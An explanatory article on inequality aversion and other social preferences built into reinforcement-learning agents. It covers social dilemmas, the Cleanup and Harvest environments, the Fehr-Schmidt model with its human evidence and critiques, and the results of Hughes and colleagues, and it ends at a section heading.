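# Inequality aversion and other built-in social preferences for cooperative AI agents

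## Social dilemmas and agents that learn from reward

Inequality aversion is a preference against differences between one's own payoff and the payoffs of others. Economists proposed it to explain how people behave in laboratory games about sharing and bargaining. AI researchers have since built it into agents, which are programs that observe their surroundings and choose actions to pursue a goal over many steps. They hope that groups of such agents will share work and use common resources without ruining them. Inequality aversion is one of several social preferences, which depend on what others receive as well as on what one receives oneself. Researchers give agents these preferences to address a problem much older than AI, in which players who each choose sensibly for themselves can all end up worse off than they needed to be.

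### The dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The smallest and most famous case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who cannot talk each choose once, at the same time. In the table, A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
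| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so two selfish players both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Recognizing this doesn't help either player, because one who cooperates alone gets 0.

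The payoffs in the table give a player two motives to defect. Greed makes the player prefer 5 to 3, and fear makes the player prefer 1 to 0. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) distinguish the two in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* because some dilemmas contain only one. In Chicken, a player gets 4 for exploiting a cooperator and 3 for mutual cooperation, but mutual defection gives the worst result, so greed is the only motive to defect. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation gives the highest payoff, 4, and a player defects only for fear of being the lone cooperator, who gets nothing. Reducing greed may therefore do little to prevent defection caused by fear.

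Few real dilemmas come down to a single choice. People who share a fishery decide every day how much to catch, they see some of what the others are doing, and they can be more or less restrained. Leibo and colleagues therefore defined the sequential social dilemma, which plays out over many steps in a simulated world. Agents learn how to behave in it, and the terms "cooperative" and "defecting" describe an agent's whole policy, the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. To check that a world is a social dilemma, researchers collect cooperative and defecting policies, let them play one another, and see whether the long-run payoffs have the same structure as the table above.

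A payoff table becomes unwieldy with more than two players. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) replaced it with two curves that plot the average payoffs of a cooperator and a defector against the number of other players who cooperate. A game is a social dilemma if everyone prefers universal cooperation both to universal defection and to being exploited, but defectors earn more than cooperators when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both. Hughes and colleagues studied a harder kind, the intertemporal dilemma, in which defecting is the best policy over any short period and the harm comes later.

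### Learning from reward

These agents learn their policies through reinforcement learning. An agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. It tries to maximize the discounted sum of all the rewards it will receive, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

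One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and η sets the size of the correction. For example, if the old estimate was 2, the agent has just eaten an apple worth 1, and the best action in the new situation has an estimate of 3, then with γ = 0.99 the target is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97. With η = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way to that target, to about 2.2. In the experiments of Leibo and colleagues, agents at first moved entirely at random to try everything, and the share of random moves then fell gradually to a tenth. Other methods adjust the policy more directly, but they also learn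 from reward by trial and error.

Two features of this process make social dilemmas hard. First, each agent usually treats the others as part of its environment, so it does not reason about what they are learning from its behaviour. Second, it gives little weight to distant consequences. At a discount factor of 0.99, an apple 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now, and one 500 steps away for less than 0.01. Even when a later loss does carry weight, the agent has to connect it with something it did hundreds of moves earlier, which researchers call the temporal credit assignment problem.

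An agent's reward can combine extrinsic reward, which comes from the environment (such as 1 for an apple), and intrinsic reward, which the designer adds or subtracts inside the agent. The agent learns to maximize the total, so a designer can build in a social preference through the intrinsic part. Suppose each player in the earlier payoff table also receives an intrinsic reward equal to 0.8 of the other player's payoff. Against a cooperator, cooperating now yields 3 + 2.4 = 5.4 and defecting yields 5. Against a defector, cooperating yields 4 and defecting yields 1.8. Cooperation is now the better choice in both cases, although the extrinsic rewards have not changed. With a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.8, a player would still do better by exploiting a cooperator (5 against 4.5). Inequality aversion is added in the same way, as a penalty for gaps between the agent's own rewards and those of others.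 Researchers then judge the group on extrinsic reward alone, since otherwise a designer could raise the score by increasing the intrinsic rewards.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Most work on built-in social preferences uses two simulated grid worlds where agents move around and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. The rules below come from Hughes and colleagues, who put five agents in each world and let each agent see only a 15-by-15 window around itself.

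In Cleanup, apples grow in a field some distance from a river. Waste drifts into the river, and apple growth slows in proportion to the waste, stopping once it covers 40% of the water. Each episode starts just past that point, so there are no apples to eat until an agent cleans the river. The agent gets no reward for cleaning, and the work keeps it away from the field while the others eat the apples it made possible. Economists call this a public goods problem.

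Harvest instead requires agents to hold back from eating apples. The chance that an empty spot regrows its apple depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it: 5% per step with three or more, 2% with two, 0.5% with one, and zero with none. An empty spot therefore takes about 20 steps on average to refill in a well-stocked patch and about 200 near a single apple, while a stripped patch stays bare until the episode ends at step 1,000. An agent that leaves the last apple so that the patch can regrow may lose it to another agent.

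In both worlds, an agent can also fine another by firing a beam at it. A hit reduces the firing agent's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, and a miss has no penalty. Agents can use fines to discipline free riders, but the method is drastic because every hit removes 51 apples' worth of reward from the group.

The Harvest game is slightly older than this rule. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, with a beam that removes its target from play for 25 steps instead of imposing a fine. The agents were purely selfish. An agent alone in a small orchard learned to harvest sustainably, so the difficulty comes from the presence of other agents. In a group, the agents grew steadily better at finding apples until, after some 900 episodes, they were stripping the orchard so fast that each collected less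 than half of what it had gathered when it moved at random. Harvests later recovered, mainly because the agents learned to remove one another from play, leaving fewer of them to harvest at any one time, rather than through restraint.

Both beams are still in use. *Gossip Agents* (2026) uses the beam that removes players, while *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) uses the fine of 50. Only removal reduces the number of harvesters, so a "sustainable" orchard can mean different things in the two papers. Map sizes and numbers of agents also vary. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) supplies fast implementations of both worlds, and *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adds hidden rules to both to test language models.

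### Measuring how a group does

The main measure is usually the collective return, the sum of all agents' extrinsic rewards over an episode. Some authors divide it by the number of agents or steps, which changes only the scale.

Equality comes from the Gini coefficient, the standard statistic for income inequality. If Rᵢ is the return of agent i and there are N agents,

E = 1 − ( Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| ) / ( 2N Σᵢ Rᵢ )

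The numerator adds up the gaps in return between all pairs of agents, and the denominator scales that sum by the total return. Equal returns give a score of 1. Equality does not measure how much there is to share, so five agents with one apple each also score 1. The formula also stops making sense when heavy fines push the total to zero or below.

Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a group that picks steadily scores about 500, while a group that strips the orchard in the first 200 steps scores about 100.

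Nash welfare combines size and balance in one number. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, compute it for Cleanup and Harvest as

NW = exp( (1/N) Σᵢ ln(1 + Rᵢ) ) − 1

and count negative returns as zero. This is a geometric mean of the returns, with 1 added beforehand and taken off afterwards so that a single zero does not wipe out the whole figure. When all agents earn the same, it equals what each of them earns. It falls towards zero as agents are left with nothing. Three invented groups of five show how the measures come apart:

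| Returns of the five agents | Collective return | Equality | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 500 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 180, 160, 140, 120, 100 | 700 | 0.89 | 137 |
| 400, 300, 0, 0, 0 | 700 | 0.37 | 9 |

From the first row to the last, the collective return rises by 40% while Nash welfare drops from 100 to 9. The middle row shows that Nash welfare does not simply penalize inequality, because the score is higher than in the first row and nobody is worse off.

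Real agents produce the same pattern. In Cleanup, Mohamed and colleagues trained five agents with an intrinsic reward for the others' gains. The group collected 1,530 apples, an average of about 300 per agent, but had a Nash welfare of only 70. It had split into eaters and cleaners, with the two poorest agents doing 96% of the cleaning and the very poorest earning nothing. Judged by collective return alone, this would have looked like a success. For a similar reason, SocialJax also counts the river tiles agents clean and the apples they leave standing.

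### Where cooperation can come from

There are three quite different ways to move players from 1 each to 3 each, and they fail under different conditions.

A designer can change an agent's objectives before it interacts with others. The resulting disposition, or social prior, applies in every encounter, as the 0.8 weight did above. Its weakness is that someone has to choose to install it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of risks from interacting AI systems, lists inequality aversion as one of the dispositions that have improved cooperation in sequential dilemmas. It also warns that changing agents' objectives is unlikely to help where private, self-interested companies develop the agents independently.

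An agent that cares only about its own reward can still learn from experience to cooperate. Suppose the two players in the table meet again after each round with probability δ, and B cooperates until A defects once, then defects forever. Steady cooperation earns A an average of 3 per round, while defecting earns it 5 once and 1 in every later round. If δ is greater than one half, cooperation earns more in total, so a selfish player in A's position cooperates. In more elaborate methods, which *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) groups under influence on others, the agent predicts how its own behaviour will change what its partner learns next, and steers the partner towards cooperation. But an agent keeps to such a learned strategy only while it brings more reward than defecting. If the two players are unlikely to meet again, A goes back to defecting.

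Rules or payments from outside can also change the game without making the players less selfish. Suppose a binding contract obliges anyone who defects against a cooperator to pay that cooperator 3. Exploiting a cooperator now yields 2, less than the 3 from cooperating, and an exploited cooperator ends up with 3, more than the 1 from defecting in return, so both players cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts with repeated play, reputation records, and a mediator to whom players can hand over their decision. Six recent language models, which all defected in the plain one-shot games, cooperated most under contracts and mediators. Tewolde and colleagues favour changing the game because it needs no goodwill from users or developers, but a contract needs someone able to enforce it.

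Different motives for cooperating can produce the same behaviour. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, point out that an agent which gives up credits to help another may care about the other or may expect a favour in return. Changing the circumstances can help distinguish motives. An agent that values its group for the group's sake should keep helping a copy of itself even when their rewards are opposed, while an agent that helps only because their goals coincide should stop. One test they propose is to vary whether the other party will ever learn of the choice. If the agent stops helping when the other party won't find out, its motive was at least partly strategic.

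Researchers who want built-in dispositions draw on human ones because people often successfully manage shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that the standard theory of selfish choice predicts they will ruin. Many lines of research attribute this to norms of fairness. Human dispositions also work at the level of the individual, so Hughes and colleagues could avoid training every agent on the group's total reward. That signal may be unavailable in practice, and it carries less information about an agent's own contribution as the group grows.

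## Inequality aversion as a preference: the formula and the human evidence

In the 1990s, economists had two sets of laboratory results that seemed to conflict. When two people bargained over a sum of money, most offered fairly even splits, and many refused lopsided ones even though refusing cost them money. When several people competed to make a deal with the same partner, they accepted results in which one side took almost everything. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) proposed that a single preference could explain both if some people have it and others are purely selfish.

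### The formula

Suppose n players receive payoffs x₁, …, xₙ. The utility of player i, meaning the quantity that the player tries to maximize, is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ · [1/(n−1)] Σⱼ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ · [1/(n−1)] Σⱼ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The first term is the player's own payoff. The second adds up how far the player falls short of everyone who has more, divides by the number of other players, and multiplies the result by α, the aversion to being behind (loosely, envy). The third does the same for the player's lead over everyone who has less, with the weight β, the aversion to being ahead (loosely, guilt). For example, if a player gets 6 while three others get 10, 6 and 2, the average shortfall and the average lead are both 4/3. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the player's utility is 6 − 0.8 − 0.4 = 4.8.

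Dividing by n − 1 stops the two penalties from growing just because the group is larger. The comparisons are also self-centred, so the player in the example minds being 4 behind one person and 4 ahead of another, but not the gap of 8 between those two.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1, and that α is at least as large as β. In a two-player game, a player who is ahead and has β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player, since the gift closes the gap by two dollars. A player with β = 1 would be willing to throw a dollar away to reduce the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A player who is behind will give up a dollar if that costs the other player (1 + α)/α dollars, which is $2 at α = 1 and $1.25 at α = 4. Some people enjoy being ahead (a negative β), but Fehr and Schmidt leave them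 out because they hardly change the outcome of the games below.

### What the formula predicts in three games

In the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier payoff table, the players' payoffs differ only when one cooperates and the other defects, and the gap is then 5. Exploiting a cooperator is therefore worth 5 − 5β, and being exploited is worth −5α. Against a cooperator, cooperating (worth 3) becomes the best choice once β reaches 0.4. Against a defector, defecting is worth 1 and cooperating −5α, so defecting stays best whatever the weights. If both players have α = 1 and β = 0.6, their utilities are:

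| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | −5, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, −5 | 1, 1 |

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are now both stable, because neither player gains by switching alone. β has removed the incentive to defect against a cooperator (greed), which turns the dilemma into a coordination problem like Stag Hunt, but α has increased the loss from cooperating with a defector (fear). If only one player's β is above 0.4, both still defect.

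The outcome two inequality-averse players reach depends on what they expect of each other. In the table, a player who cooperates rather than defects gains 1 if the other cooperates and loses 6 if the other defects, so cooperating is worthwhile only if the other cooperates with probability at least 6/7. With α = 0, the loss would be 1 and a probability of 1/2 would be enough. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, finds a similar dependence on beliefs among altruists who are unsure how altruistic their partner is. When fear outweighs greed, a cooperative and an uncooperative outcome can both be self-fulfilling, even with the same payoffs and the same correct beliefs about how common altruism is.

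The problem disappears if the players move in turn. Suppose B sees A's choice before deciding and has a β above 0.4. B will then match A's choice, so a selfish A who knows this will cooperate. Fehr and Schmidt point to experiments in which people who moved first cooperated much more often than people who chose at the same time as their partner.

The second game is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a share s of a pie of size 1, and a responder either accepts or refuses, in which case both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive offer. For an inequality-averse responder, an offer below one half is worth s − α(1 − 2s), and refusing is worth 0. The responder therefore refuses any offer below

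s′ = α / (1 + 2α)

This threshold is 0.2 when α is 1/3, one third when α is 1, and 0.44 when α is 4, and it stays below one half however large α is. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, about 60 to 80% of offers were between 0.4 and 0.5, and only 3% were below 0.2. The pattern held in Indonesia when the amount to be split was worth three months of the subjects' income.

The same preferences produce selfish behaviour when no single player can prevent an unequal result. In an experiment by Roth and colleagues (1991), nine proposers competed to make a deal with one responder, who could accept only the highest offer. In each of the four countries studied, the responder was getting the whole sum within about six rounds. A proposer who dislikes inequality still has a reason to outbid the rest, because someone will win anyway and it is better to be the winner than a loser.

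Contributions to group projects show a similar contrast. In a typical experiment, each of four people can put money into a common pot that returns 40 cents to every member for each dollar contributed. If everyone else contributes, a player who holds back a dollar gains 60 cents but loses β to guilt, so only people with a β of at least 0.6 contribute willingly. Fehr and Schmidt calculate that a single free rider among the four is enough to stop even these people from contributing, because they would fall behind. Across the studies of such games that they reviewed, 73% of subjects contributed nothing in the final round. But when Fehr and Gächter let subjects pay to reduce one another's earnings, about 80% contributed everything. In the formula, α explains this difference. People with a high α dislike being behind a free rider so much that they will pay to reduce the free rider's earnings, and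 one such person can be enough to keep a whole group contributing.

In the third game, the dictator game, the formula fails. One player simply decides what share s of a pie to give to another, who has no say. For shares up to one half, the dictator's utility is

(1 − s) − β(1 − 2s) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)s

This is a straight line in s. It rises if β is above 0.5 and falls if β is below, so the model predicts that the dictator will give either half or nothing. In an experiment by Forsythe and colleagues (1994), about 20% of subjects gave nothing, 20% gave half, and 60% gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt called the prediction "clearly refuted by the data". They suggested that guilt may grow faster than the lead. If the penalty were half the square of the lead, for example, the dictator would give a quarter of the pie. They kept the straight-line version because it is simpler and gives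 much the same results in the other games.

### How strong the aversion is in people

Fehr and Schmidt chose values for the two weights that matched the offers people made and refused in ultimatum games, rather than estimating them statistically. They assumed that α is 0 for 30% of people, 0.5 for 30%, 1 for 30% and 4 for 10%, which averages 0.85. They assumed that β is 0 for 30%, 0.25 for 30% and 0.6 for 40%, which averages 0.315. In this population, even a purely selfish proposer does best by offering one third of the money, which 90% of responders accept. A generous offer is therefore weak evidence that the proposer cares about fairness.

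Many researchers have since estimated the weights from people's choices, and Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) combined 289 of these estimates from 40 articles in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*. They put the average α at 0.467, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.302 and 0.642, and the average β at 0.331, with a corresponding range of 0.266 to 0.396. A person with these average weights would refuse ultimatum offers below about 24%. The same person would exploit a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma above, because a β of 0.331 is below the 0.4 needed to make mutual cooperation stable. Many individuals, however, have a β well above the average.

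The estimate of α has risen as the data set has grown. It was 0.426 in the first version of the analysis, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, which had only 85 estimates. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, a review of the field, report a later version with 297 estimates, in which α is 0.533 and β is 0.326. (They define α as the weight on the other person's payoff, so it appears in their text with a minus sign.)

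The evidence does not support a general rule that people dislike being behind more than being ahead. The average α is higher than the average β, but Nunnari and Pozzi did not find the difference statistically significant. In 83 of the 140 cases where researchers estimated both weights, α was no larger than β. When Nunnari and Pozzi corrected for possible publication bias, the order reversed, with α at 0.34 and β at about 0.40.

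The estimates depend mostly on the task. In the later figures, α is 0.266 and β is 0.387 in dictator games, where one person chooses who gets what. In games where both sides act, α rises to 0.727 and β falls to 0.214. Fehr and Charness suggest that players in such games are more likely to see each other as opponents. Their choices may also reflect a wish to punish unkindness. In an ultimatum game experiment by Blount (1995), responders demanded more when the proposer had chosen the offer than when a random device had set it, although the inequality was the same. Some refused unequal offers even from the random device, so a dislike of inequality was part of the explanation. But an α measured in ultimatum games probably also includes some retaliation.

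Averages also hide large differences between people. In Kerschbamer's (2015) test, people choose repeatedly between an equal split and an unequal one, which sometimes puts them ahead and sometimes behind, and the cost of choosing equality varies. In the studies that Fehr and Charness collected, the test classed only 7 to 12% of students as inequality averse, but 23 to 68% of people in broad population samples. Selfish people made up 29 to 58% of the student samples and 5 to 20% of the broad ones. *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences* (Fehr, Epper and Senn, 2023) found the same three types in four separate data sets: inequality averse, altruistic and mainly selfish. The formula therefore describes one common type of person, and its average weights may not fit any individual.

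### What inequality aversion is not

Many papers call this preference "inequity aversion", but inequity usually means an undeserved difference. If one person works for eight hours and another for one, equal pay may seem inequitable. Fehr and Schmidt treated equal payoffs as the fair outcome because laboratory subjects arrive as strangers and get their roles at random, so nobody has earned a larger share. That justification often fails outside the laboratory, and the formula has no term for effort, need or luck.

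Inequality aversion also differs from concern for the worst-off and from concern for the group's total. Suppose you must choose one of three invented allocations for yourself and two others:

| You, second, third | Your utility (α = 1, β = 0.5) | Lowest payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 5, 6, 10 | 2 | 5 | 21 |
| 4, 1, 30 | −9.75 | 1 | 35 |

An inequality-averse person with these weights prefers the first allocation, even though everyone is better off in the second. Someone who cares only about the worst-off chooses the second, and someone who cares only about the total chooses the third.

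Charness and Rabin (2002) built a rival model from the last two concerns. In their formula, a person's utility is

U = (1 − λ) · own payoff + λ · [ δ · lowest payoff + (1 − δ) · total payoff ]

where λ measures how much the person cares about the group, and δ divides that concern between its worst-off member and its total. Somebody with these preferences never wants another person to have less. Charness and Rabin tested the idea by asking students to choose between payoffs for themselves and another person. Offered 400 each or 400 for themselves and 750 for the other, 69% chose the unequal option, which anyone with a positive α should reject. That choice cost them nothing, so a selfish person could have made it too. But when the unequal option paid the chooser only 375, half still took it, giving up 25 and falling behind so that the other person could gain 350. To fit that choice, the Fehr–Schmidt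 formula needs a negative α.

Engelmann and Strobel (2004) reached a similar conclusion from experiments with about 380 economics and business students. Inequality aversion seemed to matter only where it coincided with helping the worst-off, while concern for the total payoff appeared consistently. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2006) replied that the choice of subjects had affected the result, because people who do not study economics put much more weight on equality. The high shares of inequality-averse people in broad population samples support that reply. But Nunnari and Pozzi found no significant difference between students and other people in either weight, so the subjects' background probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement.

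The ultimatum game poses the opposite problem for the Charness–Rabin formula. A responder who refuses an offer of 20% makes both people poorer, so neither altruism nor concern for the total or the worst-off can explain the refusal without a further motive such as retaliation. Rabin (1993) had already built a model around this motive, in which people reward kind intentions and punish unkind ones. Fehr and Schmidt agreed that intentions matter but left them out to keep the mathematics manageable, since Rabin's model covered only two players who choose simultaneously.

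Bolton and Ockenfels (2000) proposed a model closely related to inequality aversion, in which people compare their own share with an equal share of the group's total instead of with each other person's payoff. The two models make similar predictions for two players but different ones for larger groups. If one member of a group free rides, the cooperators all fall below the average, and they can move back towards it by reducing anyone's payoff. As Fehr and Schmidt object, the model therefore doesn't explain why people punish the free rider in particular.

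Envy-freeness, a standard from the theory of fair division, has a misleadingly similar name. An allocation is envy-free if nobody, judging by their own tastes, would prefer someone else's share to their own. Suppose Ann and Ben divide ten apples and ten pears. Ann likes only apples, and Ben likes both equally. If Ann takes the apples and Ben takes the pears, neither would gain by swapping, so the division is envy-free. An inequality-averse person who measured payoffs by satisfaction would still object, because Ann has everything she wanted and Ben has only half of what he wanted. Inequality aversion therefore needs both payoffs on a common scale, which envy-freeness does not require.

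### Does the formula predict or only fit?

When both weights are zero, the Fehr–Schmidt formula describes a purely selfish person. A researcher who chooses the weights after seeing the results can therefore always match the data at least as well as the selfish model does, so a good match alone proves little. The economist Avner Shaked attacked the theory in a pamphlet, *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion* (Shaked, 2005). In *Experimental economics*, Binmore and Shaked (2010) used the theory as a case study to argue that the field needed stricter standards. They had dropped two of the pamphlet's three main charges, about the mathematics of group projects and of competitive markets, but still argued that Fehr and Schmidt had not shown that weights taken from the ultimatum game explain behaviour in other games.

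Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that they had never claimed the ultimatum data pointed to a single set of weights. They had presented the comparison across games as a "rather crude" first test and proposed stricter ones. They also criticized Binmore and Shaked's preferred explanation, that people bring social norms into the laboratory and the way an experimenter presents a game triggers one. They argued that, without a list of the norms or a rule for which one applies, this explanation can fit any result. Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, also defended the theory and called the critique "deeply flawed". Binmore and Shaked answered in a rejoinder, also titled *Experimental Economics*, that neither reply had disputed any of their facts.

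Each side is right about a different part of the theory. For any permitted weights, the theory predicts that no proposer will offer more than half in the ultimatum game and that competition between proposers will give the responder everything. Experiments could have refuted these predictions but did not, although the straight-line formula's prediction for the dictator game failed.

The numerical match across games is much weaker evidence, because it depends on choices that the ultimatum data do not determine. For instance, Fehr and Schmidt calculated that 61% of randomly formed groups of four could sustain full cooperation when members can punish one another, and compared this with the 80% of subjects who contributed everything. The calculation assumes that the people with the highest α also have the highest β. Nunnari and Pozzi later found a correlation of only 0.04 between estimates of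 α and β.

Fehr and colleagues tested their three types more strictly by measuring people's preferences in one set of choices and then predicting what those people would choose in another. The types were stable over time. They predicted new choices as well as a model fitted to each person separately, and much better than a model that treated everyone as the same average person. This supports the view that inequality aversion is a lasting trait in some people, while others are altruistic or mainly selfish.

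## Training agents to dislike unequal rewards

The Fehr–Schmidt formula compares a single payoff for each player. That suits a laboratory game in which players are paid at the end, but in Cleanup and Harvest agents collect rewards one apple at a time over 1,000 steps. Before 2018, researchers had used the formula with learning agents only in games where the situation never changes. Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind then adapted it to sequential social dilemmas and trained groups of agents with it. Theirs is the founding experiment on the subject, and later papers regularly use their agent as a baseline.

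### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

Suppose two agents take turns eating apples, one on odd steps and the other on even steps, so that they do equally well over an episode. If a designer applied the formula to each step separately, the gap would be 1 every time, and the formula would penalize each agent alternately for being ahead and for being behind. The gap would also be 1 at every step if one agent always ate and the other never did. Applying the formula only at the end of the episode would distinguish the two cases, but each agent would then get one signal for a thousand moves, with no indication of which moves had caused it.

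Hughes and colleagues instead keep a running sum of each agent's rewards that fades with time. If rⱼᵗ is the reward of agent j at step t, its running sum is

eⱼᵗ = γλ eⱼᵗ⁻¹ + rⱼᵗ

Here γ is the discount factor, and λ is a setting that controls how quickly the past fades. Their product, γλ, is the decay. With a decay of 0.9, an apple counts as 1 when the agent eats it, 0.9 a step later and about 0.35 after ten steps. In a group of N agents, the total reward of agent i at each step is

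uᵢᵗ = rᵢᵗ − α · [1/(N−1)] Σⱼ max(eⱼᵗ − eᵢᵗ, 0) − β · [1/(N−1)] Σⱼ max(eᵢᵗ − eⱼᵗ, 0)

This is the Fehr–Schmidt formula, except that the comparisons use running sums. The first term is still the reward from the current step. At a decay of 0.9, the two agents that take turns are now only about 0.5 apart, while an agent that eats on every step eventually gets 10 ahead of one that never eats. The running sum therefore shrinks differences that come only from timing and magnifies lasting ones.

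Here is one step in full for two agents with a decay of 0.9, α = 5 and β = 0.05. One agent ate an apple on each of the last two steps while the other cleaned the river.

| | Eater | Cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Running sum after the first apple | 1 | 0 |
| Running sum after the second apple | 0.9 × 1 + 1 = 1.9 | 0 |
| Penalty | 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 | 5 × 1.9 = 9.5 |
| Total reward on the second step | 1 − 0.095 = 0.905 | 0 − 9.5 = −9.5 |

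Hughes and colleagues tried many combinations of weights and got their strongest results with these two. Both are far from the human averages of roughly 0.5 for α and 0.3 for β, but the scales differ because an agent is penalized again on every step until the gap fades. At a decay of 0.9, a single apple that puts an agent ahead brings a total penalty of 0.05 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.5. A β of 0.05 therefore acts more like 0.5 would in a one-shot game.

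The fading also makes agents compare recent rewards rather than totals for the whole episode. An agent that found plenty of food in the first hundred steps but none since will soon count as poor.

### How the agents learned

Each of the five agents saw only the area around itself and chose among eight to ten actions, which let it move, turn and fire the fining beam. In Cleanup, it could also fire a second beam to remove waste. Each agent also received every player's running sum, which agents outside a simulation would rarely have.

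The agents learned with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), in which a neural network both chooses actions (the actor) and predicts how much reward will follow (the critic). When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, the network becomes more likely to choose it again. Each agent learned from 24 copies of itself playing at the same time in separate copies of the game. The five agents in a group did not learn from one another's experience.

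To confirm that the two worlds were social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues altered them to produce agents that reliably cooperated or defected. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples where few were left. In Cleanup, they took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small reward for the group's success so that they would clean. In both worlds, the resulting payoffs met the definition of a social dilemma.

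They then trained agents in groups of five, varying how many disliked earning more than the others or how many disliked earning less, and compared them with ordinary A3C agents. The ordinary agents failed to reach a good outcome in either game.

### Each aversion worked in one game

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| **Aversion to being ahead (β)** | Large gain, if most of the group has it | Small gain when all five have it |
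| **Aversion to being behind (α)** | No gain | Many more apples eaten, even if only one agent has it, but heavy losses to fines |

In Cleanup, in groups of five agents that disliked earning more reward than the others, two agents came to consistently remove large amounts of waste. The collective return rose without the agents relying on fines, but the aversion had to be common in the group.

In Harvest, one agent that disliked earning less than others was enough to make the whole group harvest more sustainably, because it fined agents that took too many apples. The fines reduced the group's reward so much that the collective return improved much less than the number of apples eaten. Hughes and colleagues call this form of cooperation "grossly inefficient" and note that people in laboratory experiments also spend heavily on punishing one another.

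Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, including Hughes and Leibo, compared inequality-averse agents with ordinary, selfish A3C agents in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They used Cleanup and Harvest, the games in which the inventors of the inequality-averse agents had tested them. The final collective reward was 275 for inequality-averse agents and 89 for selfish ones in Cleanup, and 750 and 485 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues also trained agents with an intrinsic reward for influencing what others do, and the best versions of these scored higher still, at 392 in Cleanup and 1,073 in Harvest.

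The Harvest results leave out some runs. Occasionally an agent never learns to collect apples, and the group then does very well because it has one fewer harvester. Jaques and colleagues discarded such runs and report that Hughes and colleagues had done the same. This keeps an agent's failure to learn from being mistaken for restraint, but it also means that the published results cover only groups in which every agent learned to collect apples.

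### Why the two games need different aversions

An agent that is ahead in Cleanup can reduce its penalty by cleaning. It eats nothing while it cleans, so its own running sum falls, and the others' sums rise as they eat the apples that grow as a result. Hughes and colleagues argue that agents quickly learn to clean through trial and error, because cleaning is the fastest way to remove the penalty.

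In Harvest, agents need to leave apples alone, and the same penalty is a poor signal of when to do so. Whether an agent is ahead changes quickly, because it depends on which apples happen to be near it and near the others. Two agents that strip a patch together at the same speed receive no penalty, but an agent that eats one apple from a well-stocked patch may be penalized even though the apple will soon grow back.

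Aversion to being behind affects behavior by giving agents a reason to fire the fining beam. Suppose the cleaner in the worked example has no aversion to being ahead. If nothing else happens on the next step, the eater's sum fades from 1.9 to 1.71 and the cleaner's penalty is 5 × 1.71 = 8.55. If the cleaner fires and hits, it loses 1 for the shot, but the eater's sum falls to about −48, so the cleaner is no longer behind and its penalty disappears. In a group of five, each comparison counts for only a quarter as much, but the cleaner still does better by losing 1 to avoid a penalty of about 2.1.

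In Harvest, an agent that eats too fast gets ahead, so fines tend to hit it where and when it does the damage, and it learns to hold back. In Cleanup, fines can discourage eating, but they don't make cleaning more attractive. The aversion may even discourage cleaning, since an agent falls behind the others while it is away from the apple field cleaning.

One conference referee questioned how far Hughes and colleagues' results would generalize and thought the choice of games and settings looked like "cherry-picking", but raised the paper's score after reading the reply. Later evidence supports the Cleanup results better than the Harvest results. Mohamed and colleagues retrained the agent in 2026 with a newer learning method, and it again did far better than selfish agents in Cleanup (964 against 248). In Harvest, however, the agents fired at one another so much that the average collective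 return was −1,935, and returns varied enormously between runs.

### An early warning of long-term harm

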